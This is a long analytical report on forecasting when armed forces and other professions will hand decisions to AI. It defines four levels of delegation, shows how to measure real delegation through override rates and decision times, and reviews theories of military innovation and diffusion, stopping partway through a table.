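# Forecasting when militaries and other professions will hand decisions to AI

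## What counts as handing a decision to AI

Armed forces, hospitals and courts rely on people with long training, such as officers, doctors and judges, to do their central work. Organisation theorists call such institutions professional bureaucracies. Their trained members control who may join, who is promoted and what counts as good practice. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do parts of the work that these members regard as their own, such as identifying a vehicle in drone footage or calculating a drug dose. AI's ability to do this work does not determine whether or when the professionals will let it do so.

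Delegation means giving a machine a judgment that a professional used to make, whether by formal rule or in practice. A forecast of delegation assigns a probability and a date to that event. Two forecasters can disagree about the pace because they have different events in mind. For example, the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), and soldiers, companies and campaigners use the same words for machines under very different degrees of control.

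### Four levels of delegation

Suppose an army headquarters is hunting for a rocket launcher that has been firing on its troops. At the lowest level, AI informs. Software searches drone video and marks a vehicle on the map as a probable launcher, and an officer works out what it is and whether to attack it. At the second level, AI recommends and a person decides. The software puts the vehicle at the top of a list, proposes a weapon and waits for the officer's approval. At the third level, AI acts unless a person stops it. An armed drone picks out the vehicle and begins its attack while an operator watches, ready to abort. At the highest level, AI acts and no person can step in. The enemy is jamming the radio, so nobody can call the drone back after launch.

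The same steps exist in intensive care, where a patient may need insulin to keep blood sugar within a safe range. Software may chart the readings and sound an alert when they climb. It may propose a new dose, which a doctor must order. It may change the pump's rate itself but let a nurse override the change. Or it may change the rate with no option to override.

The levels differ in what happens when a person does nothing. If the officer or doctor does not respond, software that informs or recommends has no effect, whereas software that acts unless stopped goes ahead. The first two levels cover what Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call decision support systems, which are programs that analyse data and suggest options for a person to accept or reject.

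Official categories only partly match this scale. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, is the main American rule on weapons and sorts them by who selects the target. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes a taxonomy for medicine, *CPT Appendix S*, as part of the code set that American doctors use to report their services.

| Level of delegation | Pentagon category | AMA category |
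|---|---|---|
| AI informs | Semi-autonomous weapon, or outside the directive | Not classed as autonomous |
| AI recommends and a person decides | Semi-autonomous weapon, or outside the directive | Autonomous, Level I |
| AI acts unless a person stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Autonomous, Levels II and III |
| AI acts with no person able to step in | Autonomous weapon without operator supervision | None |

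A doctor may therefore call a program "autonomous" when it reaches a diagnosis and then waits for a physician to act, while an officer would call the same arrangement decision support. The Pentagon's directive also covers only weapon systems, so it appears to exclude software that only draws up target lists. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the directive covers AI that plans operations.

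Placing a system on the scale requires first specifying which judgment is at issue. Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group of targets, such as a formation of tanks, and leave the rest to the machine. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for single tanks, they determine which ones still belong to the formation the officer chose to attack, and it is doubtful that a person selected the targets they hit.

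The power to stop a machine counts only if a person can use it in time; otherwise, the machine is acting alone. The directive sensibly requires an operator-supervised weapon to let the operator end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Other scales have more levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which has ten and which engineers devised for remote-controlled work under the sea. Four levels are enough for comparing armies with hospitals, and historical records would seldom support more.

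### Buying, using and delegating

An institution can buy a system in one year, start using it in another, and delegate judgment to it in a third, or never delegate at all. For example, a hospital may buy insulin pumps with an automatic mode but keep that mode locked and have staff operate the pumps by hand for a decade. Purchases are the easiest of these events to count because contracts and budgets leave public records, but they are a poor guide to use and delegation. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that many states could not use new hardware to fight better because their command structures, tactics, training and support did not fit it.

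The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can do more on its own than its users let it do. According to Just Security, it can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and may intervene. Yet in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator still made the final decision on each target. In the field, then, the drone only recommended targets, although it was capable of acting unless stopped. A new instruction to operators could move every such drone up a level overnight, and purchase records would not show the change.

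### Formal and actual delegation

Delegation is formal when a rule allows the machine to act, and actual when the rule still requires a person's signature but the person almost never overrules the machine. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) discusses programs that work alone and ask for a user's approval only at risky moments, and it lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question.

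Two measurements would reveal actual delegation. One is the override rate, the share of the machine's recommendations that people reject. Taken alone it misleads, as a little algebra shows. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the person rejects, and *f* the share of right ones that the person rejects. The override rate *r* is then:

*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

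If a targeting tool errs in 5 cases out of 100, and an officer catches one error in ten and never rejects good advice, the override rate is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. The rate is also 0.5% if a better tool errs once in 200 cases and a second officer catches every error and never rejects good advice. Only the first officer has handed over the decision, even though the override rates are the same.

An investigator therefore needs to measure *c* and *f* separately, for instance by planting known errors among the recommendations. A low *c* when the person could have checked is automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong. A high *f* is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice that is right. Kahn and colleagues measured both by having people identify a target, hear advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then answer again. They also cite earlier research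 in which people made more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds on the job, actual delegation will grow as the tools improve, even if no rule changes.

The other measurement is time per decision, which limits how much a person can have checked. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's AI. The legal adviser gets thirty of those seconds. People the commander has never met took sixteen hours to assemble the intelligence behind the recommendation. The commander has time to check that they followed a procedure, but not to repeat their work.

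Reliable figures on decision times are scarce. The Israeli military flatly denied press reports in 2024 that its officers approved targets from a system named Lavender in about twenty seconds, and Kahn and colleagues judge that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics still raised this concern at a Washington hearing in September 2026. Short decision times are also ambiguous, since an experienced doctor may read an obvious scan in seconds. They are strong evidence of handing a decision to AI only if the same people also miss planted errors.

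### Why professionals may resist

A service is an army, a navy or an air force. A branch is a specialty within a service, such as cavalry or aviation, and often has its own schools and customs. Doctrine is a military's official written guidance on how it fights, which officers learn as students and apply as planners. A machine that takes over a judgment can disrupt all three, and professionals may object for several reasons that outsiders easily confuse.

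Careers are the most tangible. Officers invest years in the skills that promotion boards reward, so they gain little from a new method until boards reward it too. Stephen Rosen argues in *Winning the Next War* that a new route to promotion turns new tasks into a lasting capability. Identity is harder to measure. The strategist Luttwak argues in *Reinventing Military Innovation* that armed forces screen out or delay technologies that threaten their structures and "the ethos that goes with them".

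Liability arises because someone must answer for the result. In The Cove's scenario, the commander is legally responsible for a recommendation they did not build and cannot fully audit. Published Australian doctrine has not yet set the standard for such a decision. The article ends by reminding officers that they can refuse.

Finally, the professionals may be right that the tool does not work well enough. The Pentagon's directive lists jamming, decoys, coding errors and unforeseen battlefield situations among the causes of failure, and a tool that did well in trials may face all of them in war. But professionals can also be wrong to doubt a tool. Kahn and colleagues recall that the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian aircraft.

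A forecaster needs to know why people resist handing a decision to AI, because different events would remove each reason. Good test results should weaken honest doubt, and a clear rule on who answers for errors should ease fears about liability. Neither would do much to persuade an officer whose branch is about to lose its purpose. But people rarely state their reasons separately. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgment over autonomous weapons and begins with a twenty-seven-hour firefight that his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. The essay may well be both expert evidence about what machines would miss and a soldier's defence of his calling.

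### Three stages and four dates

To compare AI with earlier changes, a forecaster needs to record the same events in every case. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck offered a framework in a 2022 paper, which defines a military innovation as a change in the conduct of war that is meant to make a military community more powerful. Buying a device is not enough, and the change need not succeed in battle. According to *Defining Military Innovation*, an essay on their paper, they trace such a change through three stages: invention; incubation, when people experiment with the new method and refine it; and implementation across the organisation.

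Their example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it with HMS *Furious* in 1917. Inkstick Media's *Unmaking Modern Strategy* (2022) describes how experiments, war games and pressure from naval aviators in the United States then turned the carrier from a spotter for battleships into a mobile airfield. Implementation came in the Second World War.

The boundaries between stages are unclear, so this report compares cases using four dates. Invention ends with the first workable technology, when a machine can do the job in field conditions, however badly. The first career path appears during incubation, in the year when a person could first expect to reach senior rank by specialising in the new method. Implementation begins with a change of doctrine, when official guidance gives the method a main role instead of a supporting one. The transfer of authority is the date when the power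 to decide actually moves. Horowitz and Pindyck's scheme does not need this last date, since a military can change how it fights without changing who decides, but a study of delegation does.

In the historical cases, authority passed from one group of officers to another, such as from battleship admirals to aviators, whereas with AI it passes to a machine. Both kinds of change threaten careers and identity. But a program, unlike an aviator, cannot be court-martialed, so forecasts based on the older cases may underestimate the resistance that comes from liability.

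The dates also need not be evenly spaced. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, which arguably made it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. More than thirty years later, by Just Security's interpretation, American policy does not authorise any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, though the Pentagon has never said so directly.

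A military career path in autonomous warfare may be starting to form. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command with a component in each service (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would create posts, but the date to record is when those posts later lead to high rank.

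### Two forecast questions

A forecaster who answers "70%" to the question "Will the American military let AI make life-and-death decisions by 2030?" conveys very little, because the question doesn't define what counts as letting AI decide. If operators in 2030 approve strikes after a ten-second glance, some readers will count that as a yes and others as a no. Some would say the answer is already yes, because the 2023 directive does not require special senior review for certain supervised weapons that defend bases and ships by selecting and attacking incoming threats.

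A question that a third party could score looks more like this:

> On 31 December 2028, will the Pentagon's published policy allow a US military service, without approval from senior officials outside that service, to field a new lethal weapon that selects and attacks targets with no operator able to step in?

This version specifies the actor, the judgment, the level of delegation and the deadline, and it covers only formal delegation. Under the January 2023 directive, the baseline answer was no, because two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve such a weapon before fielding, after a similar review before development. The scorer would check the text on the Pentagon's directives website. The question refers to the substance of the rule rather than a paragraph number, which may change because a 2026 presidential memorandum ordered a review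 of the directive within 90 days. The question still needs a provision for awkward outcomes, such as voiding it if the Pentagon makes the policy secret.

Actual delegation needs a separate question, such as whether, by a given date, officers reviewing a named targeting system's output will reject fewer than half of the planted errors in an official test. Nobody can score that question unless the military runs such a test and publishes the result.

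## Why militaries resist new methods and what overcomes the resistance

A forecaster's starting estimate depends on what makes armed forces change, which political scientists have argued about since the 1980s. *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017) describes an influential 2006 review in which Adam Grissom sorted the research into four schools. They explain change by pressure from civilians, rivalry between services, politics inside a single service, and culture. Grissom also found that all four schools studied change ordered from the top and said little about change that begins with units in the field. *Organising Military Innovation* (Stott, Pendlebury and Tracey, 2025) still sorts the research in much the same way.

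The schools of thought imply very different dates. If civilians can force change, a determined defence minister could start moving decisions to AI within a year or two. If change has to wait for a new generation of senior officers, the 2040s are a better guess.

### Why armed forces are slow to change

In *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation*, Mitchell quotes Stephen Rosen's remark that organisations have difficulty changing because "they are designed not to change". A bureaucracy exists to perform set tasks the same way every time. Most armed forces also go for years without a reliable test of their methods, according to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*. A hospital can compare this year's deaths with last year's, but an army at peace has only exercises and simulations. These cannot fully reproduce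 a battle, and a rehearsal with two or three whole divisions costs so much that armies almost never hold one.

In war, thousands of people must act together on poor information, and a doctrine that everyone knows helps them do it. The notes suggest that on the eve of a campaign an army may prefer a poor doctrine to none, even if someone could prove it slightly wrong. The same reasoning applies to AI targeting programs. Engineers can test a program on old footage, but no peacetime trial shows how it will perform against an enemy trying to deceive it. Officers who distrust the program can therefore continue to do so in good faith, and its supporters have no way to settle the argument.

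According to the notes, officers have only one possible employer, whereas doctors and lawyers can change employers and sometimes countries. This gives officers a strong personal interest in the size, wealth and independence of their service, and a reason to keep disputes inside it.

The strategist Bernard Brodie reportedly thought that militaries readily accept improved weapons and have trouble only with what the weapons imply for doctrine, tactics and organisation. Rosen's 1988 definition of a major innovation, which Isaacson and colleagues reproduce, rests on a similar distinction. A change qualifies only if it forces one of a service's main combat arms to fight differently, alter its relations with the other arms, and abandon or downgrade its traditional missions.

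Software that marks vehicles on a map falls well short of that, because an artillery regiment can use it without becoming a different kind of unit. Drones that select and attack targets themselves might qualify, if an army that owned them needed fewer gunners and fewer officers to direct them. Most of the theories below deal with changes on this scale, so the long delays they imply apply best to the upper two levels of delegation. A tool that only recommends may meet little opposition. Its users can then stop checking its recommendations, which leaves the decisions to the tool in practice even though no one has announced an innovation.

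### Civilian pressure after a threat or a defeat

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen examined the military doctrines of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He drew on two bodies of theory, one about how organisations behave and the other about the balance of power between states.

In his account, officers left alone protect their service's budget, staff and independence. A new method would redistribute all of these, so the service keeps to its routines and stagnates. When a defeat or a growing foreign threat alarms politicians, they examine the military's plans and demand different ones. Politicians rarely know enough to design a new way of fighting, so they look for "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with civilians. They give these officers the protection and authority that their own superiors would have withheld.

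Britain's air defence is the best-known example of overcoming such resistance. In the 1930s the leaders of the Royal Air Force preferred bombers. In December 1937, with Germany rearming, the minister Thomas Inskip pressed them to put fighters first. Hugh Dowding, the stubborn head of Fighter Command, was meanwhile building the network of radar stations and control rooms that would direct the fighters in the Battle of Britain less than three years later.

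Rosen concluded that civilians had little influence on the major innovations he studied. Isaacson and colleagues report that he also argued that failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for innovation. Dowding's career partly supports Rosen's view of civilians. He had been in charge of the air force's own research and backed the first radar experiments in 1935, well before Inskip stepped in. A defender of Posen can reply that radar was of little use without enough fighters, and that the air force's leaders would have spent the money on bombers. That is fair, but it narrows Posen's theory to the claim that civilians can speed up the adoption of a method officers have already worked out. The British case does not show that civilians can produce a new method on demand.

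Another weakness is that the wider school allows several routes to change. Some of its members hold that "slack", meaning spare money and staff, also lets an organisation innovate. Isaacson and colleagues point out that slack is found in successful organisations, whereas the school's other trigger for change is failure. A forecaster who accepts both triggers could explain almost any outcome afterwards.

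To predict when a military will overcome its resistance to AI, forecasters can look for civilian leaders overriding senior officers and then protecting a particular officer who carries out the order. The 2026 presidential memorandum ordering a review of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive only partly fits this pattern. It came from a civilian, but it does not show whether the services would have objected.

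If civilians do push, written permission could follow within one to three years. Practice may lag, because armed forces have many ways to obstruct an order they dislike. The MIT notes describe how hard the American Strategic Air Command worked to keep details of its nuclear war plan from politicians and Pentagon officials.

Civilians can also slow adoption. The 2023 directive requires the services to get approval from two civilian under secretaries for certain autonomous weapons, and a disastrous AI-directed strike could lead a legislature to add further checks. The theory therefore implies long periods of little change broken by sudden shifts toward or away from AI, depending on who holds office.

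### A new path to senior rank

Rosen also began with militaries' resistance to new methods, and he looked within the officer corps for a way to overcome it. Isaacson and colleagues call his approach "professionalist" because it assumes that officers mainly want to keep their country secure and can learn without first suffering a defeat.

In peacetime, innovation starts when respected senior officers decide that the next war will differ from the last and work out how to win it. Rosen called the result a new theory of victory. The senior officers need younger ones to put it into practice, but a lieutenant who specialises in an untried method risks ending up in a branch whose officers never become generals. The senior officers therefore create commands and schools through which specialists can rise. When the specialists reach high rank, they write the doctrine and sit on the promotion boards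 that choose the next generation.

An American officer usually needs more than twenty years to become a general or an admiral, so adopting a new method takes about that long. Stephen Rosen's chief example is the American aircraft carrier. According to USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014), he counted 24 years from 1919, when the Navy's General Board first considered naval aviation, to 1943, when the doctrine known as PAC-10 appeared. Aviators at first objected when William Moffett, a battleship officer, was chosen to lead the new Bureau of Aeronautics. They accepted him after seeing how well he fought for them politically within the officer corps.

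War can speed up the adoption of new methods. Haelig (2017), in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, summarises Rosen's reasoning that units test new methods in combat at once and that deaths among officers open posts to people with different ideas. But Haelig thinks too few American officers died in the operations that followed the attacks of September 2001 to have the invigorating effect Rosen described; he counts 1,752 deaths up to December 2014. The services therefore changed at close to a peacetime pace despite more than a decade of fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq.

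The theory's main weakness is hindsight, because Rosen chose large, rare changes whose outcomes he already knew. Moffett promoted naval airships as well as carriers, and he died in 1933 when one of the airships, the *Akron*, crashed at sea. An observer in 1930 who looked only for a senior officer with a new vision would have predicted that both airships and carriers would succeed.

A promotion path is better evidence of coming innovation than a vision, and observers can see it forming because the services publish many of their promotion results. Isaacson and colleagues tested the idea on the Israeli forces from 1948 to 1982, the North Vietnamese army from 1965 to 1970, and the Chaco War of 1932 to 1935 between Bolivia and Paraguay. They found support for both senior champions and open career paths as indicators of innovation, and listed recent failure only as a possible indicator. The support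 is modest, both because Rosen assisted the team and because all three cases were successful innovations, so they cannot show how often an army opened a career path and then failed to innovate.

For AI, the sign that resistance is fading would be promotion boards repeatedly choosing officers who built their reputations in units organized around autonomous systems. New posts are an earlier but weaker sign. By 2017, Haelig had already pointed to two new Air Force career fields for drone operations.

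The implied date depends heavily on the starting year. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone video, and 24 years from then is 2041. Counting from the proposal for an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026 gives 2050. The 24-year interval comes from a single case, and its last two years fell in a world war.

Militaries may also be able to adopt AI with fewer changes to their promotion systems than naval aviation required. Carriers required pilots, whereas an artillery officer who accepts a program's advice on targets can keep the same job and prospects. The generation-long delay Rosen describes seems most likely where delegating decisions to AI would abolish the posts that now lead to promotion.

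### Fear of losing a mission to another service

Sometimes a service rushes to adopt a new method, which Harvey Sapolsky and Owen Cote attribute to rivalry between services. When two services could perform the same mission, each worries that the other will take it and the funding that comes with it. Leaders who would otherwise have resisted a method adopt it to protect their share, and their rivals have to respond.

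The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight* summarises Sapolsky's argument from 1996. In the 1950s the US Navy feared losing the whole nuclear deterrence mission to the Air Force, so it developed Polaris, a nuclear missile launched from submarines. The Navy office that developed Polaris opened in 1955, and the first submarine to carry the missiles went on patrol in 1960.

*The politics of innovative military doctrine* (Cote, 1996) compares two submarine missiles, Polaris and the later Trident II, to test whether competition between the services explains innovation better than civilian pressure or politics inside the Navy. Both missiles appeared when national leaders feared a Soviet attack on the Air Force's land-based nuclear weapons, and both offered a better alternative, but only Polaris changed nuclear doctrine. In the 1950s the services were competing fiercely and the Navy presented Polaris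 as a replacement for the land-based forces. Those forces then became better able to survive an attack. By the time of Trident II the services were cooperating, the Navy presented the new missile as a complement to the land-based forces, and no such improvement followed.

Cote's study is a stronger test than most in the field because it compares two similar weapons in one service and includes a case where doctrine did not change. But it covers only two cases, and Cote describes the link in the Trident II case as weaker. Decades of nuclear planning had passed between the two cases, so there may have been less doctrine left to change by the time of Trident II.

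Services can also agree not to compete. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, General William DePuy, who was revising the US Army's doctrine in the 1970s, thought his own service was hard enough to reform and left the Air Force's methods alone. He more or less made a private agreement with the Air Force to leave it everything beyond a certain line on the battlefield. In 1986 Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act to make the services work together. The services had opposed it, but Sapolsky observed that they later embraced cooperation because a united front stops civilians from playing them off against each other. Luttwak gives the F-35 fighter as a later example. One programme supplied a version to each of three flying services, so none of them had a rival aircraft to promote.

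Sapolsky and Cote both think that civilians can revive competition among the services. Sapolsky would do so mainly through tight budgets, which give each service a reason to expose weaknesses in the others' plans. The usual complaint that rivalry wastes money on duplication is a good argument against encouraging it, but has little bearing on whether rivalry speeds change.

Two services asking Congress to fund the same task, such as finding mobile missile launchers with autonomous drones, may be an early sign that a military will adopt AI. If the contest follows the pattern of Polaris, a working system might appear about five years after it begins. But people still decided whether to launch Polaris. Rivalry gives a service a reason to own autonomous weapons, and it encourages the service to delegate decisions to them only if faster machine decisions help it win the mission.

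AI that crosses service boundaries should be harder to introduce. If an Army program chose targets for Navy missiles, each service would depend on a judgment it did not control, and the MIT notes predict great difficulty for innovations of that type. The service components of the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command might compete, or they might divide the work and leave one another alone.

### Beliefs about what soldiers can and should do

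Kier (1999) argues in *Imagining War* that an army's culture, its shared beliefs about its mission and how to carry it out, determines which responses to civilian constraints its officers take seriously. In 1928, for example, the French parliament cut conscripts' service to one year. French officers were convinced that men with so little training could manage only slow, tightly controlled operations, so they adopted a defensive doctrine. The law did not require this, and officers with more faith in short-service soldiers could have prepared them to attack.

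Griffin reports that Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff identified three ways military cultures change. Senior leaders can reshape a culture, an outside shock can break it, or a military can copy other professional forces.

In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, Porch criticizes Kier's account of the French and British defeat. He argues that both countries had adequate doctrines but carried them out badly. Even if he is right, French culture may still have produced French doctrine, because his argument is about whether the doctrine lost the campaign.

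Isaacson and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty for forecasting from culture, which they left out of their framework because they judged its record weak. They note that Alastair Iain Johnston, who wrote a major study of Chinese strategic culture, admitted that a theory based on power and threats would have predicted his conclusions too. Cultural explanations can also be circular, since a scholar can infer a culture from an army's past decisions and then use it to explain those same decisions.

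The best defence is to compare armed forces that faced the same constraint and reacted differently, because the constraint cannot explain the difference. Griffin found that by 2017 studies giving weight to culture largely dominated the field. He thought they succeeded partly because Western armies struggling in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted to understand their own habits and gave researchers unprecedented access.

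Early evidence of cultural change would appear in what officers write and teach. If officers writing in professional journals shift from debating whether a machine may select a target to debating which targets it may select, they have become willing to consider a wider range of options. This sign is easy to misread, because officers who write for journals may not share the views of other officers.

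The theory implies that militaries will delegate some decisions sooner than others. Delegation that fits a service's idea of itself could come quickly. Ships' crews, for example, may accept a system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, since it protects them and doesn't affect command of the ship. An infantry officer's decision to open fire on people may be much harder to give up, and could stay with the officer for a generation or until a shock. But missiles also arrive too fast for a person to deal with, so the crews' acceptance wouldn't show that culture had any influence.

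Copying between militaries can mislead forecasters. Griffin cites research by Kjell Inge Bjerga and Torunn Laugen Haaland on Norway's joint doctrine as an example of how change in small states can serve real purposes unrelated to effectiveness in battle. A small army might likewise publish an AI doctrine mainly to match its allies, while its officers still make every decision themselves. The doctrine's date would then be almost no evidence of when officers hand decisions to AI.

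### Change that begins in the field

During the Spanish Civil War, German crews fired their 88 mm anti-aircraft guns at tanks and found that they worked very well. A German army review in 1937 nevertheless dismissed the gun as an anti-tank weapon. It became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War. The idea came from the crews, not from a minister, a visionary general or a rival service.

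Grissom's review identified cases like this as a gap in the research. Griffin describes many studies of them in the following decade, including Farrell's work on British troops in Helmand and James Russell's on American units in two Iraqi provinces. In these studies, change starts with units in the field. A unit meets a problem that its doctrine does not solve, and it improvises. Other units hear of the fix through friends, visits and informal networks, and copy it. Headquarters may eventually write it into doctrine and training.

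Critics doubt how often that last step happens. Sergio Catignani, whose work Griffin discusses, argued that good improvisation at the front can reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. Nina Kollars studied soldiers who built armed and armoured "gun trucks" to protect convoys. Their networks dealt well with the immediate danger but did not necessarily leave anything permanent. Neads, Farrell and Galbreath (2023), in *Evolving towards military innovation*, add that spreading a local fix across an army usually takes a formal process, which meets the same obstacles as any reform from above. By contrast, Raphael Marcus describes how the Israeli military, during its conflict with Hezbollah, tried to build formal systems for collecting what its units had learned.

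The critics' objection is much weaker for delegation to AI. Gun trucks needed steel and workshops, and a lasting programme would have needed a budget, but an officer on a night shift can stop checking a program's recommendations without anything from headquarters. The colleague who takes over in the morning may learn the habit in a day. Actual delegation could therefore spread through busy units in months while the written rules stay the same for years.

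This route has limits. Users can start accepting a system's recommendations routinely by themselves, but switching a weapon to a mode in which it acts unless someone stops it normally requires access to its software and legal permission. Units that write their own code or build their own drones could get further.

The first signs would be unofficial user guides, home-made software and shorter review times. Outsiders will seldom see these, which seriously limits forecasts based on public documents. The research behind this theory also comes largely from Western armies that gave scholars access during two counterinsurgency campaigns, and Griffin warns that such access may not last.

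### Predictions that cannot separate the theories

If a large war broke out and the armies fighting it quickly let AI systems act unless a person stopped them, every theory here could explain it. The threat would lead civilians to intervene, casualties would clear the way for younger officers, services would compete for the decisive missions, the shock would weaken old beliefs, and units at the front would improvise. Luttwak offers a simpler explanation, that leaders in war need only copy an enemy who innovates, and those who fail to react are usually defeated. Rapid wartime delegation would therefore not show which theory is right. Forecasters can still use the prediction that a large war would speed up delegation, because it does not depend on choosing among the theories.

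The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command also fits both theories. Its sponsor, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, is a civilian, as Posen's theory predicts, and it would create posts in which specialists might rise, as Rosen's requires. The carrier case is ambiguous in the same way, because Congress created the bureau Moffett led. The theories differ over what happens when the civilian sponsor leaves, and a new administration will take office in January 2029. If promotion boards then keep advancing officers from the command without pressure from above, Rosen's theory gains support. If those officers' careers stall, the change probably depended on civilians.

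Cote argues that civilian leaders can use competition between services to cause change, so rivalry and civilian pressure overlap too. The clearest evidence for separating their effects would come from a mission that only one service performs. If civilian orders move decisions to AI there as quickly as in missions that services compete over, rivalry was not needed.

The cultural and promotion explanations both predict that change will come as older officers retire. Telling them apart would require a service that reformed its promotion rules without changing its beliefs, or one whose serving officers changed their minds under the existing rules. Neads and colleagues think officers can change their minds without new promotion rules, through gradual professional consensus.

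Haelig cites a 1994 study by Captain Bradd Hayes of the US Navy, which found that no single theory was dominant in its cases and recommended combining them. This is sensible for explaining a past event but risky in a forecast, because someone who holds all five theories can find a reason to expect any date.

### Signs, delays and contrary evidence

None of these scholars gave a timetable for AI. The delays below are rough inferences from the mechanisms and from the few intervals in the cases, such as three years for British fighters, five for Polaris and 24 for American carriers. They can be checked against The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer*, which estimates that the change from wooden sailing ships to steel dreadnoughts took about half a century, and that nuclear weapons, their missiles and the accompanying doctrine took about fifteen years. The pace varied partly with how intensely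 the major powers were competing. The delays below apply only if a military can afford the new systems and reorganise around them, which Michael Horowitz treats separately as adoption capacity.

| Theory | Trigger | Early sign | Expected delay for AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian pressure | Defeat or a growing threat alarms politicians | Civilians overrule senior officers and protect a maverick | 1–3 years from intervention to new rules; longer for practice | A service lets AI act unless stopped with no defeat, threat or civilian push |
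| Promotion path | Senior officers form a new theory of victory | Boards repeatedly promote specialists in autonomous systems | 20–25 years in peacetime; less in a war with heavy officer losses | A service gives up a core judgment while such specialists still fail to reach high rank |
| Rivalry between services | A service may lose a mission and its budget | Two services seek money for the same AI task | About 5 years to a working system; delegation only if it helps win the mission | Services with no rival delegate just as fast |
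| Culture | New leaders, a shock or the example of other militaries | Officers' journals and courses treat machine decisions as a normal option | Short where AI fits the service's self-image; otherwise a generation or more | Services with very different beliefs delegate the same judgments at the same time |
| Change from below | A unit meets a problem that doctrine does not solve | Unofficial guides, home-made software, shorter reviews | Months for actual delegation in busy units; years for formal rules, if they come | Users check AI advice just as closely until headquarters changes the rules |

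## How fast new methods spread between organisations

Theories of internal resistance explain why one armed force changes early or late, but not how a successful method spreads to other forces. Researchers call this spread diffusion. Some methods become standard almost everywhere, while others stay with a handful of countries for decades. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz explained the difference with adoption capacity theory, which holds that an organisation can adopt a new method only if it can pay for the equipment and make the necessary changes in recruiting, training and operations.

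### Money and upheaval

Financial intensity is Horowitz's term for the money a method requires. It depends partly on the cost of each unit of equipment. *Power and Arms* (Larsen 2018), a master's thesis that restates the theory in detail, says the rifle had existed for two hundred years before factories made it cheap enough to appear regularly on battlefields. Low unit costs also make it easier to experiment. A B-2 bomber costs between one and two billion dollars, so no air force can buy dozens just to test the idea.

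Financial intensity also depends on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Companies spread a commercial technology, and competitors abroad copy it. Stealth technology has no such market, so few states have it. In the nineteenth century, companies built dense railway networks to ship goods. Every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them (Horowitz 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*).

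Money may matter most when a technology is new. *Financial Development and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Nanda, 2018) followed 16 major technologies across 17 countries from 1870 to 2000. Countries with deeper financial markets adopted capital-intensive technologies faster, but only in the period soon after invention. If military budgets work the same way, they will hold back early adopters of a method more than late ones.

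The Prussians' advantage was organisational capital, which is the capacity to change how people work. Horowitz uses three indicators of it. One is the critical task, meaning what members believe their organisation is for. If they confuse that purpose with one way of achieving it, they struggle to adopt any other way. The US Army in Vietnam was so committed to overwhelming firepower that it had difficulty adopting counterinsurgency methods. Likewise, officers who think an artillery corps exists to fire guns, rather than to protect the infantry, will see an attack drone as a rival instead of another tool.

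Organisations that experiment a lot should also adapt more easily. Larsen warns that research budgets are a poor measure of experimentation, because the money may only pay for improvements to the last successful method. The remaining indicator is age, an idea Horowitz took from the economist Mancur Olson. As an organisation gets older, it gains layers of command and members whose status depends on existing methods, so more people can block a change.

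Horowitz judges how much organisational capital a method requires by looking at the first organisation that used it successfully. This benchmark is imperfect because later adopters can learn from the first and may need less organisational capital.

Combining the two requirements gives four predictions. In CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), Horowitz said that expensive methods tend to help the rich get richer, while methods that require a lot of organisational change can turn an established power's routines into "a virtual albatross". The placement of nuclear weapons, carriers and suicide bombing below follows Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of his book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

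| Money needed | Organisational change needed | Likely adopters | Expected spread | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Little | Almost anyone who wants it | Fast and wide | Possibly software that labels drone video |
| High | Little | Rich, established powers | Slow, faster as costs fall | Nuclear weapons |
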